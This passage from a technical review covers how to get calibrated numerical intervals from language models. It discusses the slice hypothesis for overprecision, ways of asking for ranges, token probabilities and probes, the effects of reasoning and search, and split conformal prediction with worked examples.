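None of this explains why GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed near 60% whatever level the researchers requested. To explain it, Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model's knowledge implies a complete distribution F for an answer, but that on any one query the model draws on only a slice of F containing a share β of the probability. Under this hypothesis, the slice begins at a random quantile I, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 − β, and the model correctly reports the slice's quantiles as if the slice were the whole distribution.

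For example, if β is 0.65, one query might show the model everything from the 10th to the 75th percentile. Its 90% interval leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so the bounds lie at about the 13th and 72nd percentiles of the full distribution. The interval contains 58.5% of the probability. In general, for nominal level 1 − α:

- F(lower bound) = I + β × α/2
- F(upper bound) = I + β × (1 − α/2)
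- probability between them = β × (1 − α)

If F is calibrated, coverage is therefore β times the nominal level. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%. The observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, a fair fit given standard errors of about two points. Coverage cannot exceed β, because even a 100% interval encloses only the slice.

If GPT-4o-mini made every interval too narrow by the same factor, its coverage would rise with the requested level. On a bell curve, a factor that produces 63% coverage at the 90% level would produce 84% at the 99% level, which is 20 points more than the model achieved. The two accounts are therefore easiest to distinguish at levels near 100%. In QuantSightBench, three models did widen their intervals as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, but by too little, which is consistent with both accounts.

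GPT-4o-mini's probabilities provide some support for the hypothesis. Epstein and colleagues also computed intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible exponents, and these intervals covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the answers at the three confidence levels. The model evidently gave some probability to answers that its stated intervals excluded. But the interval score at the 90% level got worse, so some of the improvement in coverage came simply from wider intervals.

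Errors in the answer keys could produce the same plateau. If some keys are so wrong that no reasonable interval would contain them, a calibrated model's coverage will be the share of remaining keys times the nominal level, which is the same formula with a different meaning for β. The intervals computed from internal probabilities contained up to 90% of the keys, so these errors probably don't account for most of the shortfall. But they could account for part of it, which would make any estimate of β from this test too low.

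Epstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make models overprecise because a model writes out one line of reasoning and then judges its uncertainty as though that line were correct. A model that divides the area of Pennsylvania by the area of a penny might allow for error in the coin's size but not in its unit conversion. Epstein and colleagues express this as a fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, once the reasoning is taken as given. But conditioning on any information lowers average entropy or leaves it unchanged, so the formula alone isn't evidence that reasoning makes models overprecise. Hobor and colleagues found slightly wider intervals at higher reasoning effort, which doesn't obviously fit the suggested mechanism.

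The hypothesis makes much more specific predictions about a model's repeated answers to the same question. If β is 0.65 and the nominal level is 99%, the lower bound should vary from below the 1st percentile of F to about the 35th, and the upper bound from about the 65th to above the 99th. Both bounds depend on where the slice begins, so they should move together, and every interval should contain the same share of F.

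This leads to a surprising theorem. Collect the lower bounds from many queries and take their α/2 quantile, then collect the upper bounds and take their 1 − α/2 quantile. The resulting pair converges on the correct bounds of F, whatever β is. The proof for the lower bound takes one line. F(lower bound) is uniformly distributed from αβ/2 to 1 − β + αβ/2, so its α/2 quantile is

αβ/2 + (α/2) × (1 − β) = α/2

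Epstein and colleagues prove the result but report no experiment with it. Testing it at the 99% level would require hundreds of answers to each question, because only one lower bound in 200 falls below the relevant quantile. At the 80% level, a few dozen answers per question would be enough for a reasonable first test.

Several findings would count against the hypothesis that a model's stated interval is a randomly placed slice. One is low coverage even when independent answers to the same question hardly differ. Another is bounds that move apart and together across those answers instead of shifting in the same direction. The formula also predicts that, for a model with β at 0.65, 50% intervals contain the true value only 32.5% of the time. It would be wrong if the 50% intervals had about the right coverage and only the 99% intervals failed.

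Poor coverage of the combined intervals would be harder to interpret, because the hypothesis doesn't require F, the model's underlying distribution, to be correct. If F is wrong, the model will give bad intervals even with access to all of it. Any coverage test therefore tests both the assumption that the model has access to only a slice of F and the assumption that F is calibrated.

Existing data contradict the two assumptions taken together. Under them, a model's 75th percentile lies on average at the 0.5 + 0.25β quantile of the full distribution, so outcomes should exceed it between 25% and 50% of the time, whatever the size of the slice. In Lee and colleagues' tests, outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time in FreeCiv and 82.3% of the time for measles. The FreeCiv figure is not far above the 50% limit and rests on eight games, but the measles figure is far above it and covers 1,339 seasons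 in individual states. If the slices were placed randomly, outcomes would fall above and below them about equally often, so the models' expectations must have been too low.

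## Ways of asking a model for an interval

The simplest way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for two numbers. Other methods are to ask for several quantiles or a whole distribution, or to compute an interval from repeated answers or from the model's internals. Every method can produce intervals that are too narrow, but they fail in different ways, and some need access that commercial services rarely give.

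### From single probabilities to ranges

Researchers first asked models for a single probability. A model answers a trivia question and then writes "80%", for example, as its chance of being right. This is called verbalized confidence. The main alternative was the probability the model internally assigns to the words of its answer. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarizes the early results. Internal probabilities matched accuracy fairly well in models trained only to predict text, but less well after training on human feedback. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence matched accuracy better than internal probabilities did on factual questions. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues compared prompting strategies and found modest gains, but the models remained overconfident.

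Prasad and Nguyen's experiment suggests that a base rate helps more than clever wording. They had models debate copies of themselves, so each side had a 50% chance of winning. The models began with an average confidence of 64.1%. When the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, the starting average fell to 50.0%, with individual models ranging from 36% to 57%. It still rose to 57.1% by the end of the debate. Repeating a number from the prompt is weak evidence of good judgment, but it shows that models will use a base rate if they have one. When asking for a range, the equivalent is to include a list of past outcomes in the prompt, such as what the last twenty kitchens cost.

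Other lessons carry over less well. A bound has units and, unlike a probability, can be wrong by a factor of a million. A model with no information about the answers to a balanced set of yes-or-no questions can answer 50% every time and be calibrated, but it has no equivalent default range for an unknown cost. It has to express its uncertainty as a width, in the right units and on the right scale.

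### Two bounds or several quantiles

Asking for two bounds at a stated confidence level takes one prompt and one short answer, and works with any model. The request should specify the 5th and 95th percentiles, because "a 90% interval" leaves unclear how to divide the remaining 10%. Qin and Andriushchenko also ask for the median, which adds only one number to the answer and shows whether the range is lopsided.

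In one prompt, Renda and colleagues ask the model for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The extra percentiles describe the shape of the distribution and allow some checks. All five must rise in order, and they should fit the shape stated in the model's response.

Sets of quantiles can fail the second check without looking wrong. The prompt's own example for a city's average summer temperature, supposedly a normal distribution, has quantiles of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees. A normal distribution with quartiles at 24 and 28 has its 5th and 95th percentiles at about 21.1 and 30.9, so the example's outer values are too close together. The prompt's examples for house prices and shopping carts have the same flaw. A model that copies these patterns may give ranges that are too narrow.

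The upper quantiles deserve particular attention. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), models gave five quantiles for quantities in simulated worlds. At long horizons, more capable models had worse CRPS because of errors in the upper tail, although they did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds. Lee and colleagues found no such reversal in FreeCiv, so the pattern isn't universal, but a test with a single threshold could miss this kind of failure.

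### A named distribution with parameters

In their main prompt, Renda and colleagues ask the model to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and give its parameters. An interval at any level can then be calculated from the distribution, and the quantiles are always consistent with one another. The drawback is that the parameters are often on a different scale from the quantity being estimated.

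The lognormal distribution suits costs because it allows only positive values and has a long upper tail. Its parameters, μ and σ, describe the logarithm of the cost:

- median = exp(μ)
- 90% interval = exp(μ − 1.645σ) to exp(μ + 1.645σ)

It is easy to enter the median as μ instead of its natural logarithm, so the prompt includes a warning about this. For a median of 30 dollars, the correct μ is ln(30), or about 3.4. Writing μ = 30 gives a median of about ten trillion dollars. It is also hard to judge σ by eye. For a renovation with a median cost of $100,000, a σ of 0.3 gives a 90% interval of about $61,000 to $164,000, and a σ of 0.6 gives about $37,000 to $268,000.

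The width of a beta distribution, which is used for proportions, is even harder to judge from its parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), so α = 3 and β = 7 give a mean of 30%, as do α = 30 and β = 70. The first pair gives a 90% interval of about 10% to 55%, and the second gives about 23% to 38%.

The prompt also includes a warning about units. If a question asks for an answer in millions of dollars, a typical funding round of 3.5 million should be entered as 3.5, not 3,500,000. Llama 3.1 8B got the units wrong so badly that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models', and Renda and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis. A quick way to catch both kinds of mistake is to convert the parameters into a median and a 90% interval and check those before using the parameters.

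*LEAP* (2026) describes a forecasting method in which the model supplies only a central estimate, and a fixed table sets the uncertainty according to the kind of evidence. This removes the model's overprecision, but the accuracy of the widths then depends on the table. Where past data provide a starting distribution, the method also rejects any estimate more than four standard deviations from that distribution's mean. Such estimates usually result from a unit mismatch, an outdated value or confusion between two assets.

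### Probabilities for preset bins

Another method fixes the ranges and asks for the probability of each. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a survey of methods for questioning human experts, describes the usual steps. An analyst asks the expert for a minimum and a maximum, divides the range between them into equal bins and asks for the probability of each bin. In a variant called the roulette method, the expert distributes chips among the bins.

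Bins seem to reduce overprecision in people. In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge reported that people who assigned probabilities to a full set of bins ended up with wider ranges than people who stated two bounds directly, and the wider ranges contained the answer more often.

Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on language models. The nearest test is LifeEval, in which Michael and colleagues asked models for the probability that a lifespan fell within each of four nested ranges. The models were underconfident about the widest range, so an interval based on their answers would have been too wide for its confidence level, whereas the usual fault is being too narrow. This is encouraging, but lifespans are an easy subject, and nested ranges overlap while bins do not.

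The bins have to extend far enough. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the cost of a renovation, in thousands of dollars:

| Cost | Under 60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | 100–130 | 130–170 | Over 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The 5th percentile is 60. The 95th is somewhere above 170, but the answer doesn't show where. If the analyst splits the last bin and the model assigns 5% to 170–220 and 2% to anything higher, the 95th percentile is about 190. Using the model's minimum and maximum as the outer edges would be worse, because an overprecise model would probably set them too close together.

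Bins can also reveal the answer. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave models factual questions either alone or with four answer options. On a hard set of questions, the options cut the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 45 percentage points to about 4. They also raised its accuracy from 35% to 73%, since the right answer was always on the list. Bins centred on the true cost would help a model in the same way, so a fair test needs bins chosen without knowledge of the answer.

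Models also tend to round. In LifeEval, 91% of the probabilities from models without special training in reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. A bin that should get 2% may therefore get 0% or 5%, which matters most in the tails.

Asking for probabilities may change the estimates they belong to. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on probability problems, asking for several candidate answers with or without a weight for each. Requesting weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using or ignoring the weights when averaging the answers in a given reply changed these measures by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from the request rather than the averaging. These problems called for a single probability, so the result may not extend to bins, but it's a reason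 to test bins before relying on them.

### Many sampled answers

A model that samples its answers with some randomness gives different numbers when asked the same question repeatedly. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these numbers form a 90% interval without the model being asked for one. The range from the smallest to the largest of n independent answers contains, on average, (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the distribution, so 20 answers are just enough to cover about 90%, and the bounds are still noisy.

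The answers have to come from separate queries. Jhang points out that five estimates in one reply are not independent samples, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

An interval built from repeated answers depends on what each query asks for. If the prompt asks for the best estimate of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, a good model will answer 50 every time. The resulting interval would have no width, while the correct 90% interval runs from about 42 to 58. Repeated best estimates capture the variation in the model's central estimate but not the randomness of the outcome. For forecasts, each query should ask for one possible outcome. Even then, a model that confidently recalls a fact incorrectly will give the same wrong number each time.

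The amount of variation depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Epstein and colleagues propose tuning it by trying temperatures from 0.2 to 1.5 on questions with known answers and keeping the one with the best interval scores, with an extra penalty for low coverage. They didn't run the experiment because so many queries would have cost too much.

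### Quantiles of repeated bounds

Epstein and colleagues' other proposal also uses repeated queries, but each query asks for a lower and an upper bound. For an 80% interval from 40 queries, the combined lower bound is roughly the fourth-lowest of the 40 lower bounds, and the combined upper bound is the fourth-highest of the 40 upper bounds.

This estimator assumes the perception-tunnel hypothesis, under which each query reveals only a random slice of the model's distribution. Suppose the slice always holds 65% of the probability. A single 80% interval then contains only 52% of the distribution. An interval from the median lower bound to the median upper bound still contains 52%. An interval from the lowest bound to the highest contains too much, close to 87% with many queries. The estimator uses quantiles between the medians and these outermost bounds, which gives 80%.

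Measured as a share of the distribution, the standard error of each combined bound under the hypothesis is

(1 − β) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where β is the size of the slice, p is α/2 and n is the number of queries. With β = 0.65 and 40 queries, this is about 1.7 percentage points. Epstein and colleagues' formula has √(1 − β) in place of 1 − β. This appears to be a slip, because the positions of the bounds are spread evenly over a stretch of width 1 − β, and the standard error is proportional to that width.

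The method depends on the slice being equally likely to start anywhere it fits. If every query showed the model the same central slice, all 40 answers would be identical and the combined interval would still contain only 52%. Stray errors can instead make the interval too wide. If more than a tenth of the replies had an upper bound in the wrong units, one of those could become the combined upper bound. Someone using the method should therefore look at the individual replies before combining them.

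### Token probabilities

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In principle, these probabilities define a whole distribution over numbers without repeated sampling.

The calculation is harder for numbers with several digits. If each digit is a token, the probability of "1" followed by "2" covers 12, 120, 1,250 and every other number that starts with those digits. *LLM Processes* (2024) separates 12 from the rest by adding an end-of-number marker and including its probability. Multiplying the probabilities along each sequence then gives the probability of each number, but this requires checking many sequences.

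Epstein and colleagues avoided this by asking GPT-4o-mini for a single whole-number power of ten. They took the 20 most likely first tokens, sorted the exponents by probability and added them to a set until their total probability passed the requested level. The interval ran from the lowest exponent in the set to the highest. This method raised coverage from 63% to 85% at the 90% level.

The interval score got worse at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3, possibly because a single stray exponent can greatly widen the interval. It improved from 55.6 to 52.7 at the 95% level and from 237.6 to 191.0 at the 99% level. The method also needs access to the probabilities, and of the three commercial models in the main comparison, only GPT-4o-mini came with enough of them.

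Token probabilities are less informative after a model has written out its reasoning. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of C as the next token is little evidence of whether C is right. The same would happen with a number. Token probabilities are therefore most useful when the model answers immediately, without estimating step by step. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated probabilities were only slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

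### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small network trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes on Llama-2-7B as it read series of numbers. They sampled 100 continuations of each series from the model and trained the probes to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the activations alone, before the model had written any digits. The probes first predicted the order of magnitude and then the value on that scale, because a few large numbers would otherwise have dominated the training.

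On new series similar to those used in training, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples. For a probe trained on real data, the figure was 88.5% on other series from the same datasets and 82.1% on datasets it had not seen. For a probe trained only on artificial series, it was 67.7% on real ones.

These percentages are shares of the model's own samples, not of the true next values. Recovering the model's distribution doesn't make it calibrated. If all of a model's samples for the cost of a renovation lie between 90 and 110 and the actual cost is 130, even a perfect probe will report an interval that misses it. The probe is faster than sampling. In a test against the true next values, its point predictions were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. But it requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't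 provide, and each model needs its own probe.

### What the wording changes

Naming the confidence level has the clearest effect. When Qin and Andriushchenko added a 90% level to their prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67.0% to 73.6%. The intervals also became more useful overall, as the interval score on logarithms (lower is better) fell from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Opus 4.6.

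Stating the confidence level in the prompt closed about a third of the gap to 90% coverage for each model. However, the results without a stated level aren't really evidence of overprecision, since a model may have been giving something like a 70% interval.

Raising the requested confidence level is less effective. For the three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose. Asking for 99% to get a real 90% interval is therefore unreliable. It can also fail completely, since GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed flat as the requested level rose in Epstein and colleagues' test.

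Renda and colleagues found that other choices had little effect on accuracy or calibration. They asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for a distribution's parameters, five quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question) and the temperature for GPT-4o or the reasoning effort for o4-mini.

That result applies only to careful prompts. All three requests asked for uncertainty about the right quantity and warned about units, so their similar performance doesn't show that a careless prompt would do as well. With only 178 quantities, an improvement of a few percentage points in coverage could also have gone unnoticed.

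### Reasoning effort and skipped questions

Many models let the user set how long they reason before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko found that more reasoning generally improved intervals, while Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Three models appear in both tests, which makes the disagreement easier to examine. Each cell gives the result at low effort, then at high effort.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals, Qin and Andriushchenko | Median error, Hobor and colleagues | No usable answer, Hobor and colleagues |
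|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 72.6% | 23.6%, 22.9% | 1.8%, 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 72.7% | 79.6%, 82.4% | 11.5%, 10.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, 65.0% | 15.9%, 20.9% | 21.5%, 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 76.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 70.6%, 37.3% | 16.8%, 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not tested | 5.9%, 24.2% | 88.8%, 0% |

The oddest results are due to skipped questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner often used up its 2,000-token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. It answered only about 45 of the 400 questions, and those were easier than average, so its median error looks excellent. At high effort it answered all 400, and its error rose to 24.2% because the hard questions were now included, not because more reasoning made the model worse. Gemini 3 Pro shows a milder version of the same effect.

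Skipping can't explain Opus 4.5's results, because it answered nearly everything at every level. Its error on population statistics barely changed, but its coverage on news forecasts rose by seven points. Error and coverage are different measures, and an interval can improve while its central estimate stays the same. But when Hobor and colleagues pooled the models, they found no significant change in coverage, even though the intervals became wider relative to the estimates.

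A more likely reason is that the models had different information to work with. In Qin and Andriushchenko's comparison, every question came with background information. Hobor and colleagues' models had to answer from memory, and longer reasoning can't recover a statistic that a model never learned. Renda and colleagues' models also answered from memory, and reasoning effort made little difference there either.

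The evidence in favour of reasoning is also weaker than it looks. With about 1,000 questions, each coverage figure has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so only Opus 4.5's gain is clearly larger than the noise. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78.4% coverage. A figure such as 65.36% (rounded in the table) can't come from exactly 1,000 answers, so Qin and Andriushchenko's results must leave out some answers or average several runs. Medium effort is a reasonable default, with higher effort for questions that come with material to work through. Any comparison of settings should use only the questions that the model answered under all of them.

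### Search

The two teams also seem to disagree about whether search helps. Qin and Andriushchenko report that letting models search news articles generally improved their intervals, most of all for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Hobor and colleagues found that web search made estimates worse overall. A model's estimate was closer to the truth with search than without it on only 39.8% of the matched questions.

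In both tests, however, weaker models benefited most. GPT-5.2 was the least accurate model at low effort in Hobor and colleagues' search test, and its median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6. That result is based on 32 questions and could be due to chance. Search increased median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the stronger models Qin and Andriushchenko tested also did no better with search. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search and between 76.0% and 78.4% with only background information, depending on reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5's coverage was 68.0% with search and between 69.9% and 72.7% without it. The differences are small, and they don't suggest that search helps these models much.

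Whether searching helps probably also depends on the type of question. News articles often report the latest value of the quantity being forecast. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that don't appear in published sources, so a search is likely to find a similar number for a different age group, year or definition. Searching did the most harm on the American health survey, where it improved only 25% of the estimates, and was nearly neutral on salaries and international health statistics.

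Hobor and colleagues call their search experiment preliminary. It used 25 questions from each of four sources, and the paper gives the number of models as six in one place and four in another. It measured the error of the central estimate, not coverage, so it doesn't show whether search improves intervals. For now, search makes most sense when someone has probably published the answer or a recent value of the same quantity.

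### A prompt template

Each of the following five lines is based on a finding, but nobody has tested them together. The user fills in the parts in brackets.

| Line of the prompt | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Estimate [quantity] for [case and date], in [unit]. [Source or rule] will settle the answer. | Unit errors made Llama 3.1 8B's answers useless in Renda and colleagues' test. |
| Give the uncertainty about this single value, not about the average of similar cases. | An interval for the average was far too narrow for single measurements in Stoudt and colleagues' iron ore example. |
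| Here is what similar cases turned out to be: [list]. | A stated base rate brought average confidence from 64.1% to the correct 50% in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. |
| Give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the first and a 5% chance that it is above the last. | Naming a 90% level raised GPT-5.4's coverage by seven points in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. |
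| If you lack information, widen the range instead of declining to answer. | Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to a quarter of Hobor and colleagues' questions. |

The second line needs changing when the question is about an average. The last line is for large batches of questions, where nobody can reply to the model. In a conversation, a clarifying question is often more useful than a very wide range.

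## Correcting intervals with conformal prediction

Even with a careful prompt, a model's 90% intervals will probably contain fewer than 90% of the answers. But if the same model has already given intervals for questions with known answers, the size of its past misses shows how much to widen the next interval. Conformal prediction does this with a short calculation, and the proof that it works assumes nothing about how good the model's intervals are or how its errors are distributed.

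### The procedure

Statisticians call the version below split conformal prediction, because it keeps the cases used for the correction apart from any data used to build the forecasts. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, developed it for pairs of quantiles, and Epstein and colleagues applied it to the ranges that language models write out. It has four steps:

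1. Collect n past questions with known answers, the calibration set, and have the model state a range from l to u for each, using the same prompt as for future questions.
2. Give each range a score of max(l − y, y − u), where y is the true value. The score is the distance by which the range missed, and it is negative if the range contained the true value.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
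4. Subtract that score from the lower bound of each new range and add it to the upper bound.

For costs, it makes sense to take natural logarithms of all the bounds and true values first, so that the correction is a ratio instead of a number of dollars. Suppose a model has given 90% ranges for 19 renovations that have since finished. Four of them, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Stated range | Final cost | Score on logarithms |
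|---|---|---|
| 100–150 | 120 | −0.18 |
| 40–60 | 62 | 0.03 |
| 50–70 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 200–260 | 392 | 0.41 |

The cost of 90 exceeds the upper bound of 70 by a factor of about 1.28, and the logarithm of that factor is 0.25. The cost of 120 lies inside its range and is closer to the lower bound, which gives ln(100/120), or −0.18. Sorted, the 19 scores might be:

−0.22, −0.18, −0.17, −0.14, −0.12, −0.10, −0.08, −0.06, −0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.41

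Eleven of the 19 scores are negative, so the stated ranges contained 58% of the costs. The rank for a 90% interval is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.25. The correction therefore divides the lower bound of every new range by 1.28 and multiplies the upper bound by 1.28. A stated range of 80–120 becomes about 62–154.

When a model's ranges are too wide, the score at the chosen rank is negative, and the same four steps narrow the ranges.

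### Why coverage follows from ranking

The 19 finished jobs and a new job have 20 scores in total, though the new job's score is still unknown. Exchangeability means that shuffling the 20 jobs would not change their joint distribution. So if there are no ties, the new job's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20.

The widened range contains the new cost exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest past score. This happens when at most 17 past scores lie below the new score, which means it ranks between 1st and 18th among the 20. The range misses the new cost if the new score ranks 19th or 20th. The chance that the range contains the new cost is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%.

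*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is exact even for small samples. The guarantee relies only on exchangeability. A model with terrible ranges gets the same coverage as a good one but needs a larger correction.

The argument also explains why the rank depends on n + 1. With 10 past jobs and a 90% target, the new job brings the total to 11, so the formula gives rank 10 and coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Using the 9th smallest score, because 9 is 90% of 10, would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. In general, Romano and colleagues prove that coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), provided no two scores are equal. Ties can push coverage above this range.

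### How many past cases it takes

If the calibration set is too small, the rank in step 3 is larger than the number of scores. With 8 cases at the 90% level, 0.9 × 9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score. The only range with guaranteed coverage would then be infinitely wide. The rank is at most n when

(1 − α) × (n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1

A calibration set therefore needs at least 9 cases for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition as α ≥ 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration cases.

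At these minimums, the worst miss determines the correction. For a 95% interval, the 19 renovations give a score of 0.41, which widens 80–120 to about 53–181. If somebody had typed the last cost as 3,920 instead of 392, the result would have been about 5–1,800. The 90% interval would not have changed, because it uses the 18th score. The largest misses in a small calibration set are worth checking by hand before relying on it.

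The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the correction from any one usable set can achieve less. If the 19 jobs happened to be easy to estimate, the correction will be too small for all later jobs. With 19 independent cases, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and there is roughly a one-in-twelve chance that it is below 80%. The standard deviation falls to 3 points with 99 cases and to about 1 point with 999.

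### Adding a fixed amount or scaling by width

The procedure above adds the same amount to every range. Hobor and colleagues instead scale the correction by the model's own stated width. Their questions include both percentages and quantities in the thousands, so a fixed amount would have been far too large for some and negligible for others. They divide the distance between the model's central estimate and the true value by the width of the stated range:

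score = |y − estimate| / (u − l)

If q is the score at the chosen rank, the corrected range runs from estimate − q × (u − l) to estimate + q × (u − l). If the model gave a wide range for a hard question, the correction for that question is larger. This helps if the model's wider ranges go with larger errors, a relationship that is stronger in some subjects than in others.

The drawback is that the corrected range is always symmetric around the estimate. Renovations overrun more than they undershoot, and a model that allows for this may give an estimate of 100 and a range of 90–140. The next table shows where four methods add the extra width when each correction doubles it from 50 to 100.

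| Method | Corrected range | Below the estimate | Above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–140 | 10 | 40 |
| Add a fixed amount in dollars | 65–165 | 35 | 65 |
| Add a fixed amount on logarithms | 73–173 | 27 | 73 |
| Scale by total width around the estimate | 50–150 | 50 | 50 |
| Scale each side separately | 80–180 | 20 | 80 |

Adding a fixed amount makes the range less lopsided but not symmetric. Scaling around the estimate completely discards the model's judgment about direction. With a smaller correction, scaling can also remove values the model had included. If q were 0.5, the range would become 75–125, which leaves out 130.

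Scaling each side separately preserves the shape, but it is fragile when one side is very short. If a model gives an estimate of 100 and a range of 99–140, and the true value is 90, the value falls below the range by nine times the length of the lower side. A few scores like this in the calibration set could make every later range about ten times as wide. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, saw extremely wide intervals for this reason. Adding a fixed amount gave the narrowest intervals on all 12 of their datasets, which included house prices and medical spending. Scaling each side, or adding an amount proportional to the total width, made intervals from less than 1% to about 15% wider, with nearly the same coverage.

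Those intervals came from statistical models trained on a single kind of quantity, so the result may not hold for a language model that answers questions about many kinds. For costs and other positive quantities, adding a fixed amount on the log scale seems the best default. It handles quantities of different sizes, keeps some of the original interval's lopsidedness and can't produce a negative lower bound.

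None of these methods is ideal for a model that consistently guesses low, as models did for strategy games and measles cases. Romano and colleagues describe a version that corrects each end separately. At the 90% level, it allows 5% of true values below the range and 5% above. If the upper bounds are usually too low and the lower bounds needlessly low, both ends move up. Each end then needs at least 19 calibration cases instead of 9. The intervals can also be wider. In their experiments with neural networks, the average width grew from 1.40 to 1.58 units at about the same coverage. These drawbacks are often worth accepting for cost estimates, because the person who pays for an overrun cares mainly about the upper bound.

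### Corrected ranges from language models

Both teams started with very poor raw intervals and report that correcting them brought coverage close to the nominal level. In Hobor and colleagues' test, coverage rose from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and data source. Epstein and colleagues report nearly perfect calibration at every level for all three of their main models.

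Good coverage is what the proof promises when the calibration and test questions come from the same pool, so these results mainly confirm that the teams applied the method correctly. The interval score is more informative, because it also penalizes width. These are Epstein and colleagues' scores, averaged over GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (lower is better):

| Nominal level | Score before correction | Score after correction | Reduction |
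|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The paper's abstract instead reports a 54% reduction, which matches only GPT-4o-mini's result at the 99% level, where the score fell from 237.6 to 109.0. Users who want 90% intervals can expect an improvement of about a quarter on questions like these. For GPT-4o-mini, conformal correction also beat the intervals computed from token probabilities at all three levels, with a score of 20.8 versus 33.3 at the 90% level, for example.

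Epstein and colleagues' models gave their bounds as whole powers of ten, so many scores are equal, and the correction can move both bounds only by whole powers of ten. The method would probably do better if the exponents had decimals.

Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5, which makes the corrected intervals 4 to 10 times as wide as the stated ones. They conclude that the intervals had to become only 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula adds q full widths on each side of the estimate, so it multiplies the width by 2q. With q at 3, an estimate of 20% with a stated range of 15% to 25% would get a corrected range of −10% to 50%. Cutting that range off at zero loses no coverage, but 0% to 50% is still too wide to be very useful.

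Their calibration sets were also small, with at most 30 cases each, because they corrected each combination of model, effort and source separately and used 30% of the answers for calibration. At the 95% level, the largest score sets the correction for any calibration set of 19 to 38 cases, so one bad answer could determine the width of all the other intervals. Their recommended minimum of 15 cases is too low for the usual guarantee, which would require the 16th smallest score. Using the largest of the 15 scores instead guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75%, coverage. The shortfall is small, but a correction based on so few cases is very noisy.

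### Language models as graders

Developers often have one language model grade another's output, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5. The grade may differ from the one a person would give, so it can have an interval too. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built 90% intervals for the human rating, with GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 as graders. They applied nine conformal methods to the scores that each grader internally assigned to the possible ratings, rather than asking the graders for ranges.

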